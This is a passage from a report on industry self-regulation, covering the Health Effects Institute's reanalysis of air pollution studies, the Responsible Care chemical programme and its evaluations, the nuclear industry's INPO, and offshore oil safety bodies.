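Auditors first compared random samples of 250 questionnaires and 250 death certificates from each study with the computer files. They found that a programming error had removed about 1 per cent of the follow-up time in the Six Cities data, mostly from two of the cleaner cities. In the Cancer Society data, other errors had left out 7,706 women who used to smoke and 5,421 deaths among women. Correcting these errors made no material difference to the results. The auditors could not check the Cancer Society study's pollution figures because the original records were unavailable, so the team compiled its own from government databases and got essentially the same findings.

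The team then repeated the original calculations. The relative risks in the table compare death rates in the most and least polluted cities.

| | Six Cities | American Cancer Society |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the study | 8,111 | 552,138 |
| Cities with fine-particle data | 6 | 50 |
| Gap in fine particles between the most and least polluted city (micrograms per cubic metre) | 18.6 | 24.5 |
| Relative risk of death, original study | 1.26 | 1.17 |
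| Relative risk of death, reanalysis | 1.28 | 1.18 |

Reproducing the original results confirmed only that the calculations were right, so Krewski's team also tested whether the link held under different assumptions. They added factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, and tested city-wide ones such as income, temperature and the number of hospital beds. Most made little difference. The link was stronger among people who had not finished high school. In the Six Cities data, it weakened considerably when the team accounted for the fall in pollution during the study, but remained statistically significant.

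When the team added sulphur dioxide, a gas that also comes from burning fuel, to the Cancer Society analysis, the link between particles and deaths weakened, but sulphur dioxide was still linked to deaths. Adjusting for similarities between neighbouring cities also reduced the effect of particles, though the institute's reviewers warned that this adjustment might have gone too far. The team concluded that more than one component of the pollution might be responsible for the deaths.

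Lobbyists working alone with these data could have built a campaign on the missing women or on sulphur dioxide, and environmental groups could have quoted only the matching risk figures. Because the institute published everything together, neither side could easily cite just the findings that suited it. Scientists with a single funder have more trouble being believed. *Reanalysis of the DEMS Nested Case-Control Study of Lung Cancer*, an industry-funded re-examination of research on diesel exhaust, notes that some critics might accuse its sponsors of influencing the work.

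### What happened to the pollution rules

The EPA had set its 1997 limits before the reanalysis began, and the institute timed the project to inform the agency's next review. The annual limit later fell from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 (Weinhold, 2013, *New Primary Standard Set for Fine Particulate Matter*), and then to 9 in 2024. Hundreds of other studies had appeared by 2012, so the lower limits can't be attributed to the reanalysis alone. But it removed the objection that nobody independent had checked the two studies on which the first limits relied.

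Opponents kept raising the objection. Congress subpoenaed the data in 2013, and Dockery told The Harvard Crimson that releasing volunteers' personal information would be unethical. Scott Pruitt, who ran the EPA in 2018, revived the charge of "secret science". By then another Harvard team had studied records from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for older Americans. Other researchers can also obtain these records. According to Harvard Magazine (2018), the team found that fine particles raise death rates even at levels below the legal limit.

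Jones (2026) reports in *EPA Air Standards and Public Health Risks* that a federal appeals court upheld the present limit in June 2026, and that a month later another court told the EPA to decide by February 2027 which areas meet it. But the agency has become less interested in what the science implies. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on health gains when it sets pollution limits.

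### The German carmakers' own association

Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW have all helped to fund the institute through their American businesses. In Europe, they instead funded the European Research Group on Environment and Health in the Transport Sector, based in Berlin, from 2007 to 2017. Fortune (2018) called it a "research and lobby group" and listed the parts maker Bosch among its founders.

In 2014 the association commissioned an experiment at a laboratory in New Mexico. Ten macaques sat in airtight chambers and breathed fumes from a recent diesel car, with cartoons playing to keep them calm. The study was meant to show that new diesels were much cleaner than old ones and did not harm health, according to *German trio face criticism over monkey diesel tests* (Hilliard, 2018). Evidence that diesel was safe could have helped the companies keep European tax breaks for the fuel, as Mother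 Jones pointed out in *German Automakers Funded Tests That Exposed Humans to Toxic Car Exhaust Pollutants* (2018). The researchers never completed a report of the findings.

When the experiment became public in January 2018, German newspapers reported that the association had also funded a test on people. According to WGBH (2018), 25 healthy volunteers at Aachen University had breathed nitrogen dioxide, a gas in exhaust fumes, for several hours at a time. Volkswagen, already disgraced for cheating on diesel emissions tests, apologised for the monkey study.

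Much of the outrage was about testing on monkeys and people, but carmakers are not the only ones to have done this. The EPA used to run a laboratory in North Carolina where paid volunteers inhaled soot. The monkey study's greater scientific weakness was that its sponsors wanted a particular result and nobody was required to publish a different one.

The association had a research advisory board, and a company statement quoted in The Car Guide's *BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen on the Hot Seat for Diesel Emissions Testing* defended the monkey study by saying that the board had recommended it. A panel of scientists was evidently not enough protection without a second funder and a duty to publish. Still, one abandoned experiment may not be typical of the research the association funded over ten years.

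### Slow, narrow and dependent

The most common complaint about the institute is that it is slow. In 1986, when the institute was six years old, Congress's auditors found that it had 49 projects under way but had completed only four, according to GAO's *Air Quality Standards*. The reanalysis took more than three years, but the EPA had already acted, so the public did not have to wait for it as they had waited for proof against leaded petrol.

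The institute's remit is also narrow. It studies what pollution does to people and leaves others to check whether carmakers report their emissions honestly, so Volkswagen's cheating was outside its work. Since 1980 it has expanded to study pollution from oil and gas wells and particles from sources other than exhaust pipes. But it can't make a government act on its findings.

The institute's most pressing problem is now its dependence on its funders' goodwill. Its design protects scientists from pressure over a particular result, but either funder can still pay less, as the government recently has.

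The EPA awarded the institute three five-year grants of $25 million each, in 2011, 2015 and 2020. The EPA's *Health Effect Institute (HEI)* records that the last of these ended on 31 March 2025. The next grant began five months later and is worth $15 million over five years, a cut of 40 per cent before inflation. It comes from the EPA's air office, which also writes the pollution rules. The agency has broken up its separate research office, according to E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence*.

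The institute's accounts for the year to June 2025 already show the imbalance. Income from the EPA's air pollution grants fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributed about $5.3 million in both years. However, the EPA also paid $5.1 million for research on oil and gas, more than twice as much as the year before, so the government still paid more than industry in total. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it received that year.

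The institute doesn't say how much of the industry money goes to air pollution research. If most of it does and the companies keep paying at the same rate, they will provide well over half of that programme's budget, although the board and committees will still separate the companies from the scientists. The institute expects to fund 20 to 40 studies under the new grant by August 2030.

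## Chemicals: the Responsible Care programme

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, commits its members to polluting less, whereas the Health Effects Institute can only show what pollution does to people. Economists have been able to test the programme unusually well because they can use America's public register of toxic emissions to compare members with the many chemical companies that never joined.

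### From Canada to Bhopal

The programme's principles predate the Bhopal disaster, which led to their spread. In 1983 the Canadian government commissioned twelve chemical industry leaders to study how far it should regulate the industry. Jean Bélanger, who led the Canadian producers' association, asked members to sign a statement of guiding principles. The study, published in February 1984, ten months before Bhopal, included the statement. The association launched Responsible Care in 1985. According to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *Responsible Care timeline*, a panel of academics, environmental leaders and community members began meeting in 1986 to criticise the industry from outside.

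After Bhopal, Bélanger briefed Union Carbide's head office on what the Canadians had done, according to the Chemical Institute of Canada's *Responsible care*. The American industry adopted the guidelines in 1988, and members of its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, ratified the programme in October 1989.

Chemical companies needed to repair their reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Sulphuric acid makers had founded the association in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. By the late 1990s it had about 180 members, which produced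 most of the country's chemicals by volume.

### Tasks without targets

American members accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered areas such as preventing pollution, running processes safely, planning for emergencies with neighbours and overseeing distributors. They set tasks but no emission levels. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. A company could comply by redesigning a production process or, as King and Lenox point out, by using less paper in its offices.

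Each company assessed its own progress every year in a report that its chief executive had to sign. Nash explains in *Industry Codes of Practice* that companies at first had no deadline for carrying out the codes, and that only a consultant who tabulated the results knew how any one company was doing. In 1996 the association's board set a deadline of the end of 1999 and began giving the names of lagging companies to one of its committees, so that board members and staff could urge them to do more. In 2000 it decided to rank members on parts of the codes and circulate the ranking among them.

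These are the informal pressures that sociologists expect to work, but the association took years to apply them. A board member described its approach in 1998 as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade. Some reportedly resigned under pressure. *Policing Pollution* (1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already listed collective-action problems among the programme's weaknesses.

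The National Association of Chemical Distributors, which started a similar code in 1991, did remove members. In 1995 it expelled three companies that refused to let an outside firm check their environmental policies, and it later removed nine more for refusing an inspection. The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required manufacturers to audit them, and a distributor that failed to satisfy the manufacturers could lose its supplies.

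The manufacturers were also less open than their codes required. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, telephoned 192 member plants to ask nine questions about their policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that 58 per cent responded, and only 17 per cent of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

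### Did members cut their emissions faster?

King and Lenox used the emissions register to compare members with the rest of the industry from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity, using weights based on the government's thresholds for reporting accidental spills. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol.

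Large plants also emit more than small ones, and some products are dirtier to make than others. For each year and each branch of the industry, King and Lenox estimated what a plant with a given number of employees would normally emit. They then scored each plant on the difference:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions expected for the plant's size and sector

They standardised these scores and averaged them for each company, giving larger plants more weight.

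Large companies, well-known companies and those that mostly made chemicals were the most likely to join, as expected, since they had the most to lose from a bad reputation. But companies whose plants polluted more than was typical for their size and sector were also more likely to join, as adverse selection predicts. King and Lenox found no sign that this problem grew over time, with dirty companies rushing in or clean ones leaving. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully than other companies did.

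King and Lenox then measured how much relative emissions improved from one year to the next after the programme began. Negative numbers in the table mean that members improved more slowly than non-members.

| Model | Effect of membership on yearly improvement | Standard error | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, pooled | −0.045 | 0.014 | Yes |
| Companies, fixed effects | −0.070 | 0.040 | No |
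| Plants, pooled | −0.021 | 0.008 | Yes |
| Plants, fixed effects | −0.009 | 0.021 | No |

The pooled model compares members with non-members after adjusting for size, sector, visibility and current emissions. It uses all the data, but any difference between the two groups that King and Lenox did not measure could distort the result. If members had already made the easy, cheap cuts, for example, their slower progress would look like a lack of effort.

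The fixed-effects model compares each company only with itself over time, which removes the influence of any lasting differences between companies. Its estimate of the effect of membership depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, because membership never changed at the others. The margin of error is therefore much wider.

Membership may have made a difference even though its effect was not significant in the fixed-effects model. The company estimate became more negative, and its 95 per cent confidence interval, from about −0.15 to +0.01, lies almost entirely on the harmful side. The interval for the plant estimate is more evenly balanced around zero. King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

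Meanwhile the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate hardly changed, so comparing only members' totals before and after 1990 could give Responsible Care too much credit. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it. The emissions register, then only a few years old, may also have put pressure on companies that nobody had watched before.

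### Allowing for who joins

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, argue that this evidence could not settle whether the programme cuts pollution, because companies choose whether to join. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is, while companies that were going to cut pollution anyway might join for the good publicity, which would make it look more effective. They also distrust the production figures in the register, because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth was supposed to report a ratio of 0.8 but might write 8 or 80.

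The researchers solved this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey make Dow Chemical clean up a plant there, joining Responsible Care costs Dow less, because it already has to do some of the work. If Dow joins, all its plants join, and one of them may be in Louisiana, where New Jersey's regulators have no power. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner than similar plants outside the programme, the programme is probably the reason. Economists call such an outside influence on the decision to join an instrumental variable.

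The method would give misleading results if Dow's engineers learned something in New Jersey that made it cheaper to clean up in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this problem and tried other instruments, such as whether a company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care began.

A 2013 study used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with an equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase cancelled out roughly four years of progress. Membership also raised pollution relative to a plant's size by 15.1 per cent. In an earlier draft of the study, an increase appeared in only some versions of the calculation. The finding that members did not cut pollution faster is therefore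 more secure than the finding that membership increased it.

If membership did make plants dirtier, the most likely reason is that it served as the insurance King and Lenox described, so companies had less need to spend money on cleaner equipment.

### Bringing in outside auditors

King and Lenox thought self-regulation might need sanctions from "informed outsiders" who could inspect a company's performance. They contrasted Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's inspection body, which has a government regulator behind it. Since the mid-1990s, the chemical association had offered reviews in which a team of industry managers and some outsiders visited a company. The team checked whether the company had, say, a written plan for transport accidents, but not whether the plan worked. The company owned the report and decided who could see it.

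In 2002 the association announced a tougher system, partly because government rules had come to cover most of the programme's original activities. The share was 75 per cent by then, compared with 13 per cent in 1988, according to a 2013 draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado. From 2005 every member had to have accredited, independent auditors examine its headquarters and some of its plants, and to renew its certificate every three years.

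The final version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), tested whether this reduced emissions. It covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of certification = change at members' plants − change at other plants

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a new federal law. In the draft by Vidovic and colleagues, emissions were falling in both groups, and certification did not change members' rate of decline. There was a hint of larger reductions in 2009 and 2010, possibly a delayed benefit, but the average effect in the published study was still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

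The content of the audits may explain this. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress towards them, but they did not require any particular level of emissions. An honest auditor could therefore certify a plant with high emissions if its managers had the right procedures.

### Fewer accidents, perhaps

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran reached a more favourable result when they turned to safety. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their data included 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They reported that membership cut the likelihood of such an accident by 69.3 per cent.

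The size of the benefit depends heavily on the method. The researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show a higher raw accident rate at members' plants (1.59 per 100 plants a year) than at other plants (1.12).

| Method | Accidents at members' plants, per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Raw comparison with other plants | 0.47 more |
| Matching each plant with similar ones | 0.66 fewer |
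| Modelling the decision to join as well | 2.99 fewer |

A raw comparison makes the programme look worse than it is if members run more dangerous plants, as they may well do. Matching accounts for differences that researchers can measure, such as the number of employees and past safety inspections. The third method, which produced the 69.3 per cent figure, is also meant to account for differences they can't measure. Its instrument was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. The law already required companies to cut these, so companies that emitted a lot of them could join more cheaply.

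This third estimate looks too large. It implies that without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had 4.31 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the actual rate at non-members' plants. The instrument would also be misleading if plants that handle hazardous air pollutants are more accident-prone for reasons the model left out. The result was significant only at the 10 per cent level, not the usual 5 per cent, and the effect on fatal accidents was not significant. The matching estimate is more believable, and the researchers estimate that even a reduction of that size would save about $180 million a year.

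Any benefit may have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in members' accidents. They suggest that the programme may have worked only in its early years, or that other companies had caught up. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018), a later study of 1,136 plants, found that certification by outside auditors made no significant difference to the likelihood or severity of accidents.

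### Why safety and pollution might differ

If Responsible Care did prevent accidents without reducing emissions, the simplest explanation is that preventing accidents saves companies money. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and raises its insurance premiums, and injured workers may claim compensation. Many of the chemicals in the emissions register were unregulated, so a company that released less of them often gained nothing. Preventing accidents can also cost less than cutting pollution, which usually requires new equipment. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that managers can prevent many accidents just by attending to safety, because workers want to stay alive and will follow their lead.

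The programme was well suited to getting managers' attention. It required chief executives to sign a safety report and answer to their peers at regional meetings, and it required plants to audit themselves. These measures did not pay for new equipment such as scrubbers. Ethyl Corporation had likewise made its lead factories safer without making its product safer.

Chemical companies also had a reason to care about each other's accidents, because an accident at one could harm the others. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that this harm increased after a major crisis in the industry and decreased after Responsible Care began. This suggests that the programme shielded members from the consequences of others' accidents, which would weaken their motive to press careless companies to improve.

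The codes cover more than emissions and accidents. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized member companies. Some said the programme had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". Nearly all had become more involved with their neighbours, and all 16 had begun auditing the safety of the companies that carried their chemicals. A handful had dropped distributors that fell short. The interviews suggest that members found it easier to impose standards on their business partners than on themselves, but they can't show whether any of these changes prevented harm.

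### The industry's own figures

The American Chemistry Council now publishes results every year. In its *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025), members report cutting hazardous air pollutants by 6 per cent since 2017. They also report that "intensity" fell by 39 per cent for sulphur oxides, 15 per cent for nitrogen oxides and 14 per cent for greenhouse gases. Intensity normally means emissions per unit of output, so a company that expands can lower it while releasing more pollution in total.

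The safety figures are better. According to the council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026), recorded injuries and illnesses among employees have fallen by more than 26 per cent since 2017, and members are three times safer than the chemical business overall. Serious leaks, fires and similar events are down by 24 per cent. However, the reduction in distribution incidents since 2017 shrank from 35 per cent in *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers* (2025) to 26 per cent in the following year's edition.

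None of these trends is compared with the trend among non-members, which was also the flaw in the claim that emissions halved in the 1990s. The claim that members are three times safer does compare them with others, but it doesn't adjust for differences in company size or products. It is also based on everyday injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters.

The American Chemistry Council treats the programme's record as an argument against some regulation. In 2024 its vice president for Responsible Care, Mitch Toomey, praised the programme for "eliminating the need for unnecessary and duplicative regulatory burden". Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's accident study, however, recommends self-regulation only as a complement to federal safety inspections and fines, which applied to every plant they examined, inside the programme or out. The EPA has since proposed to rescind accident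 safeguards it adopted for chemical plants in 2024, including a requirement that some plants consider safer technology. In comments posted by the California Attorney General, a group of states and municipalities asked the agency to withdraw the proposal and described recent chemical accidents in their areas.

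## Nuclear power: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

Responsible Care expelled no members in its first decade. American nuclear utilities gave their own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), much stronger ways to pressure members. INPO inspects and grades every US nuclear power station, announces the grades to all the utilities' chief executives together, and lets the industry's insurer use them to help set premiums.

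### Why the utilities founded it

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident called for strict government standards but also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear utilities founded INPO that December, two months after the commission reported.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the best-known account of what followed. The title echoes a speech in which Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". He was right, Taylor and Wolak explain in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (2012), because a country can make electricity without uranium, so voters frightened by one accident can demand the closure of every reactor. Several European countries decided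 to abandon nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan.

The utilities also shared a financial risk. The Price-Anderson Act limits what the industry must pay after a nuclear accident, but since 1975 it has made all reactor owners share the cost if the damage exceeds the responsible company's insurance. At the time of Three Mile Island, each owner could owe up to $5 million per reactor. The limit is now more than $150 million. A utility that runs its own plants safely can therefore owe a large sum because another utility was careless.

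Ellis (2015), a former head of INPO, explained why the model works in a talk titled *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*. Ellis credited William Lee of Duke Power with leading the effort to found INPO and said that the founders gave utilities an ultimatum to join. The founders considered a board of outsiders but feared that the industry would not accept its authority, so utility chief executives run INPO's board. INPO pays its inspectors as much as they could earn at a utility and, unlike the American Petroleum Institute, leaves lobbying to a separate organisation.

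### From the site visit to the private meeting

*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the Deepwater Horizon commission's 2011 report, describes INPO's inspections. INPO visits each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies' plants for that visit. The team spends two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, where it examines everything from maintenance to how the operators perform in a simulator. It doesn't use a checklist, because INPO wants managers to aim higher than the legal minimum.

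INPO then briefs the utility's chief executive in front of the managers who run the plant. The company has to reply with a plan for dealing with each problem, and INPO follows up more closely if the plant is doing badly.

Each site gets a grade from 1, the best, to 5. In 2011 about 40 per cent of sites had a 1, 40 to 50 per cent had a 2, and 10 to 15 per cent had a 3 or 4. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

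Once a year, INPO's president gathers the chief executives (26 in 2011) in a private room and reveals every site's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 must explain why on the spot. One chief executive told Rees that the ranking "kind of hits you right between the eyeballs" and called the method "management by embarrassment". At dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, INPO names only the plants that got a 1. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told Claims Journal in 2010 that "when the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately".

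The grades also affect insurance premiums. Nuclear plants insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that the utilities own. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office, but may not take copies, and they charge highly rated plants less. Resigning from INPO to escape a punishment is hardly an option, because the utility would have to convince the insurer that it had arranged equally good oversight, which none has ever tried to do.

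INPO has no legal power to close a plant. But Ellis testified that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded several companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed specific safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. INPO also meets the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and notifies the NRC of serious problems at particular plants.

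### Peach Bottom

Some members challenged INPO's authority during its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that strengthened it, according to Wallace (2011), in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)*. The Peach Bottom case, which involved a Philadelphia Electric plant in Pennsylvania, made INPO's reputation.

Zack Pate, then INPO's president, described the institute's dealings with the Peach Bottom plant in a January 1988 letter. Philadelphia Electric's president forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). INPO's inspectors found declining performance at the plant in December 1984. A year later they found standards "unacceptably low" and gave the plant a grade of 5. INPO sent letters, made an extra visit and met privately with the company's leaders, but Pate found them defensive. In October 1986 the inspectors saw some improvement and raised the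 grade to 4.

The utility then hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The engineers saw operators asleep or inattentive on duty, tried and failed to get the company to act, and reported them to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Peach Bottom to shut down. Witnesses later described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and one reported an occasion when everybody in the room was asleep.

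The Deepwater Horizon commission credited INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown of Peach Bottom, but in Pate's own chronology, the reports of sleeping operators prompted it. An INPO grade of 5 is supposed to lead to a shutdown, yet the plant ran for about 15 months after receiving one. INPO had identified the problem early but had been unable to make the company fix it.

INPO had more success after the shutdown. Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and reorganised its management, mostly by moving the same people into new jobs. INPO and a panel of executives from other utilities insisted that head office was at fault. Inspectors gave the plant another 5 in September 1987. In the January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. According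 to TMIA (2019), a campaign group, Austin resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter. Other top managers also lost their jobs. The NRC fined the company a record $1.25 million and proposed fines for 33 operators (Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*). The NRC let the plant restart in 1989.

INPO was probably right that head office shared the blame, since the NRC also rejected the company's attempt to blame only the plant. But INPO removed the managers only after a government order had closed their reactors and the company needed permission to reopen them.

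### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing a cracked nozzle on top of the reactor vessel when the nozzle tipped to one side. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten a hole the size of a football through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held the water in. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called it the most serious safety issue at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

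The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* concluded that the damage was preventable. In 1993 a group of utilities with the same make of reactor had warned that leaking nozzles could corrode the vessel. The group expected routine inspections to catch a leak in time but never checked whether its members were carrying them out properly. One Davis-Besse engineer had not read the group's report. A video from 2000 recorded workers' astonishment at "mountains" of boric acid on the vessel, and the company restarted the reactor without removing all of it. At least 11 times from 1994 on, managers deferred a plan to cut larger access openings, which would have made cleaning easier. The NRC shared the blame because it had wanted the nozzles inspected by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February 2002.

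INPO had been inspecting American plants about every two years while acid built up on the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, but its visits did not get the vessel cleaned. In a confidential report on the incident, which was leaked to the New York Times, INPO warned that the root cause, putting production ahead of safety, might be a problem across the industry (Schaefer, 2002, in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*).

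Connecticut had a bad surprise like Davis-Besse in the 1990s, when all four of its reactors were shut down at the same time. Senator Joseph Lieberman told a hearing that they had gone from among the best run in the industry to the NRC's list of the most troubled (Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Oversight*, 1999).

### Who deserves credit for the improvement

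American plants nonetheless run far better than they used to. Wallace, a former utility executive, compared a typical plant in the 1980s with one in 2011.

| | 1980s | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% | 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per year | 7 | 0 |
| Workers' radiation exposure | Met legal limits | One-sixth of the 1980s level |

Before Three Mile Island, U.S. reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years without a major accident. Since then, roughly a hundred reactors have run for more than forty years without another meltdown. At a rate of one meltdown per 400 reactor-years, there would have been about ten. A rate based on a single accident is very rough, but luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

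Rees attributes much of the change to what he calls communitarian regulation, in which the utilities came to see themselves as a community and held one another to shared standards. He later wrote the qualified defence of self-regulation with Gunningham, and INPO is probably the strongest example in favour of self-regulation. But every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemical companies.

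Taylor and Wolak list several other possible causes. The NRC tightened its oversight after 1979. Through mergers and contracts, experienced operators came to run more of the plants, and the number of companies running plants fell from 45 in 1995 to 25. Some states changed how they paid for nuclear power. For example, from 1988 California paid a fixed price for electricity from the Diablo Canyon plant that was well above its running costs, so the owner earned more by keeping it running. Later, many plants began selling into wholesale markets, which had a similar effect. Operators also learned from experience. French plants, which had standard designs, reached high efficiency sooner than American ones.

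These causes explain the rise in output better than the gains in safety. Output was already rising before INPO existed, from less than 50 per cent of the maximum in the early 1970s to about 60 per cent in 1980. Owners also had a commercial reason to raise it, but much less to gain from reducing workers' exposure to radiation.

Taylor and Wolak also cite a study that found the risk of unplanned shutdowns fell faster after Three Mile Island and fell most at the plants that had been worst. INPO's pressure on poor performers would produce that pattern, but so would a stricter regulator. The Peach Bottom case suggests that INPO and the NRC accomplished more together than either would have alone, because INPO could diagnose bad management and the NRC could close the plant.

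Commercial pressure to keep a plant running can also work against safety. A nuclear plant costs around $15 per megawatt-hour to run, and in the summer of 2011 the price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000. Taylor and Wolak warn that such prices could tempt the owner of an ageing plant to keep it running when it should be shut for safety reasons.

### Candour and secrecy

INPO does not publish its grades or inspection reports. It once circulated the reports to every utility, hoping to shame the worst performers, but Rees read dozens of them and found that inspectors were "pulling their punches" because chief executives feared the consequences. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and Ellis testified that discussions became more open. Inspectors also depend on plant workers to report problems, and workers may say less if they expect newspapers to quote them.

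In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group that Ralph Nader founded, asked the NRC for reports that INPO had given the agency. In the resulting lawsuit, a federal appeals court ruled seven to four in August 1992 that the government could withhold business information that a company had volunteered and would not normally publish, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992).

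The group obtained some reports anyway. In December 1993 it compared INPO's findings at 56 plants with the NRC's public reports and found that the NRC had mentioned fewer than half of the problems. For example, INPO had recorded 35 faults in operators' training and qualifications, and the NRC had addressed only 13. The NRC replied that INPO finds more problems because it looks at more than safety (Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*). This broader scope may explain much of the gap, but operators' training and qualifications clearly affect safety.

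The early reports are good evidence that secrecy makes inspectors franker, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from knowing whether anyone acts on their findings. People living near Peach Bottom could not look up the plant's failing grade while it was still running. The NRC could partly protect them, but it received the same warnings and took more than a year to act. Good grades sometimes become public, as when the electrical workers' union IBEW reported that an Arkansas plant had risen from a 3 to a 1 in two years.

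### What the oil industry built

The Deepwater Horizon commission thought offshore drilling needed its own INPO, with expert inspectors, support from chief executives, and audit scores that companies would report to their boards and insurers. The commission considered the new body's independence from the American Petroleum Institute essential. It also suggested that the government could make membership a condition of drilling, because the oil belongs to the public.

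The commission recognised that copying INPO would be difficult. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few well-known designs, while drilling companies move between sites and compete on technology they want to keep secret. Drilling companies also feared that working together on safety would expose them to antitrust claims. Ellis similarly said that utilities mostly served separate regions and had few secrets to protect. Hospitals and refineries have also looked at the INPO model, and some people have proposed it for AI companies.

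In 2011 the oil industry set up the Center for Offshore Safety, but placed it inside the American Petroleum Institute. The centre has its own board and operates separately from the institute's lobbyists. It promotes outside audits of companies' safety management and publishes members' accident figures only as combined totals. The government began requiring offshore operators to have safety management systems in 2010 and later required outside audits of those systems, but it did not make companies join the centre.

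The industry moved faster on equipment for stopping a spill. In July 2010, before the commission reported, four of the five largest oil companies founded the Marine Well Containment Company and committed $1 billion to it. They planned a system that could collect up to 100,000 barrels a day from a blown-out well 10,000 feet down. The commission called this promising but noted that companies were already drilling deeper than that, and that the system would not work if a rig collapsed on top of its well, as one had in the Gulf of Mexico in 1979. It also worried that the funding would not last, because after the Exxon Valdez accident oil companies had promised to fund research on cleaning up spills and soon lost interest.

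## Airlines: sharing safety data with competitors and the regulator

American airlines share more of their safety information than nuclear utilities do. They share records of near misses and of thousands of ordinary flights with one another and with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The industry's leaders also asked to be regulated, which is unusual.

### Asking for rules

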